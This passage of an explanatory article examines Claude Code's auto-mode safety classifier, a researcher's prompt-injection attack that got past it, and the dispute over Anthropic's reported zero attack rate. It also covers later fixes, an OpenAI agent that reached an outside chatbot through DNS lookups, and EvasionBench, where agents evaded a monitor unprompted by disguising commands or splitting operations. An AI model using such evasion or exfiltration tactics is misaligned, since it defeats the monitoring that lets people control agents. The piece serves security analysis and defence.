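His result therefore refutes the broader claims but not the reported zero, which covers only the attacks in the set. "We've pretty much mitigated every attack" is hard to defend when a single researcher could produce a reliable one less than three weeks after the announcement.

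The attack also casts doubt on an argument for layered defences. According to Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had written that training, scanning and the classifier could together reduce injections by unseen attacks to approximately zero. If the model follows 0.09 per cent of attacks and the classifier misses 7 per cent, about one attack in 16,000 should get through, provided the two defences fail independently. But an attack in which every step looks reasonable is likely to get past both, because the same disguise works against each.

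### Did the zero mislead users?

Rehberger thought that Anthropic was sending mixed messages by publicising a rate of zero and then declining to treat a working attack as a vulnerability. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* defends Anthropic's reply as honest, because no classifier is guaranteed to catch every determined attack, but argues that the company should never have marketed the zero rate as a property of the product.

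Much of the announcement counts in Anthropic's favour. The company described the test in detail, gave the classifier's 7 per cent miss rate and admitted that auto mode did not remove all risk. It also compared auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts, which is a much lower standard than preventing every attack. Rehberger's result does not show that auto mode is worse than that user. He did not test human reviewers, and people who approved an obviously dangerous command 86 per cent of the time would probably have approved his harmless-looking steps too.

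The announcement was less helpful about what users should do. It recommended personal review for changes to critical systems, but the user in Rehberger's attack had asked for a summary of a web page, which few people would consider high-stakes. It did not advise users to run Claude Code on an isolated machine, and they did not learn that Anthropic regarded isolation as the real boundary until Rehberger published his account of the company's reply.

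Anthropic had also been more cautious a few weeks earlier, when it warned about fixed sets of attacks in the Opus 5 system card. It left that warning out of the announcement, although the Trajectory Labs test used a fixed set. The people affected by the new default were probably more likely to read the announcement than a system card.

The fairest conclusion is that Anthropic reported the measurement accurately but encouraged users to rely on it too much. The company never formally promised a security boundary, but it made the feature the default and its staff joked about having defeated the lethal trifecta, so it could expect customers to treat the feature as protection. A developer who had read the later reply first would have had good reason to isolate Claude Code before letting it work unattended.

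### Changes in September and October

Anthropic released several relevant updates to Claude Code within a week of Rehberger's post. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, stopped auto mode from automatically approving some attempts to obtain cloud passwords or avoid network limits. It also made Claude ask once before reading files outside the project, and let users block such reads entirely. The next day, Anthropic added an option for unattended machines that blocks any action that would otherwise need a person's approval.

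Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that these changes stop Rehberger's attack. Most of them narrow what auto mode may approve, so they help only if an attack attempts an action they cover. The September release also fixed an ordinary bug in Claude Code's isolation, which had failed to block a forbidden website if the address ended with a full stop.

Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a container or on a virtual machine, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. Willison agreed. These measures would have limited what the attacker's code could reach and where it could send data, but they would not have stopped Claude from running it.

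Isolation has weaknesses too. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the same network lookup system that Rehberger had used to get data out of Claude Code in 2025. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first lookup that got an outside reply. OpenAI then added two separate controls, either of which would have blocked the connection, and limited the lookups its agents could make.

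That month, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that isolation is only a small part of the solution, because useful agents need some access to outside information and something must judge what passes through. If another model judges it, people have to trust that model as well. A classifier like auto mode's is therefore still useful inside an isolated environment, where its mistakes do less harm.

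Research published on 24 September suggests that agents can also get around a monitor without an attacker's help. EvasionBench, by David Schmotz and colleagues, gave agents 50 tasks that required an operation the monitor prohibited. The agents knew about the monitor, and nobody told them to evade it. With three tries at each task, some evaded it up to 88 per cent of the time, for example by disguising commands or splitting an operation into smaller steps.

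On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It added that the data in its August article applied only to Claude Code. The 720 attempts therefore do not measure how well auto mode protects users of the other apps, which may have different tools and access to different accounts.
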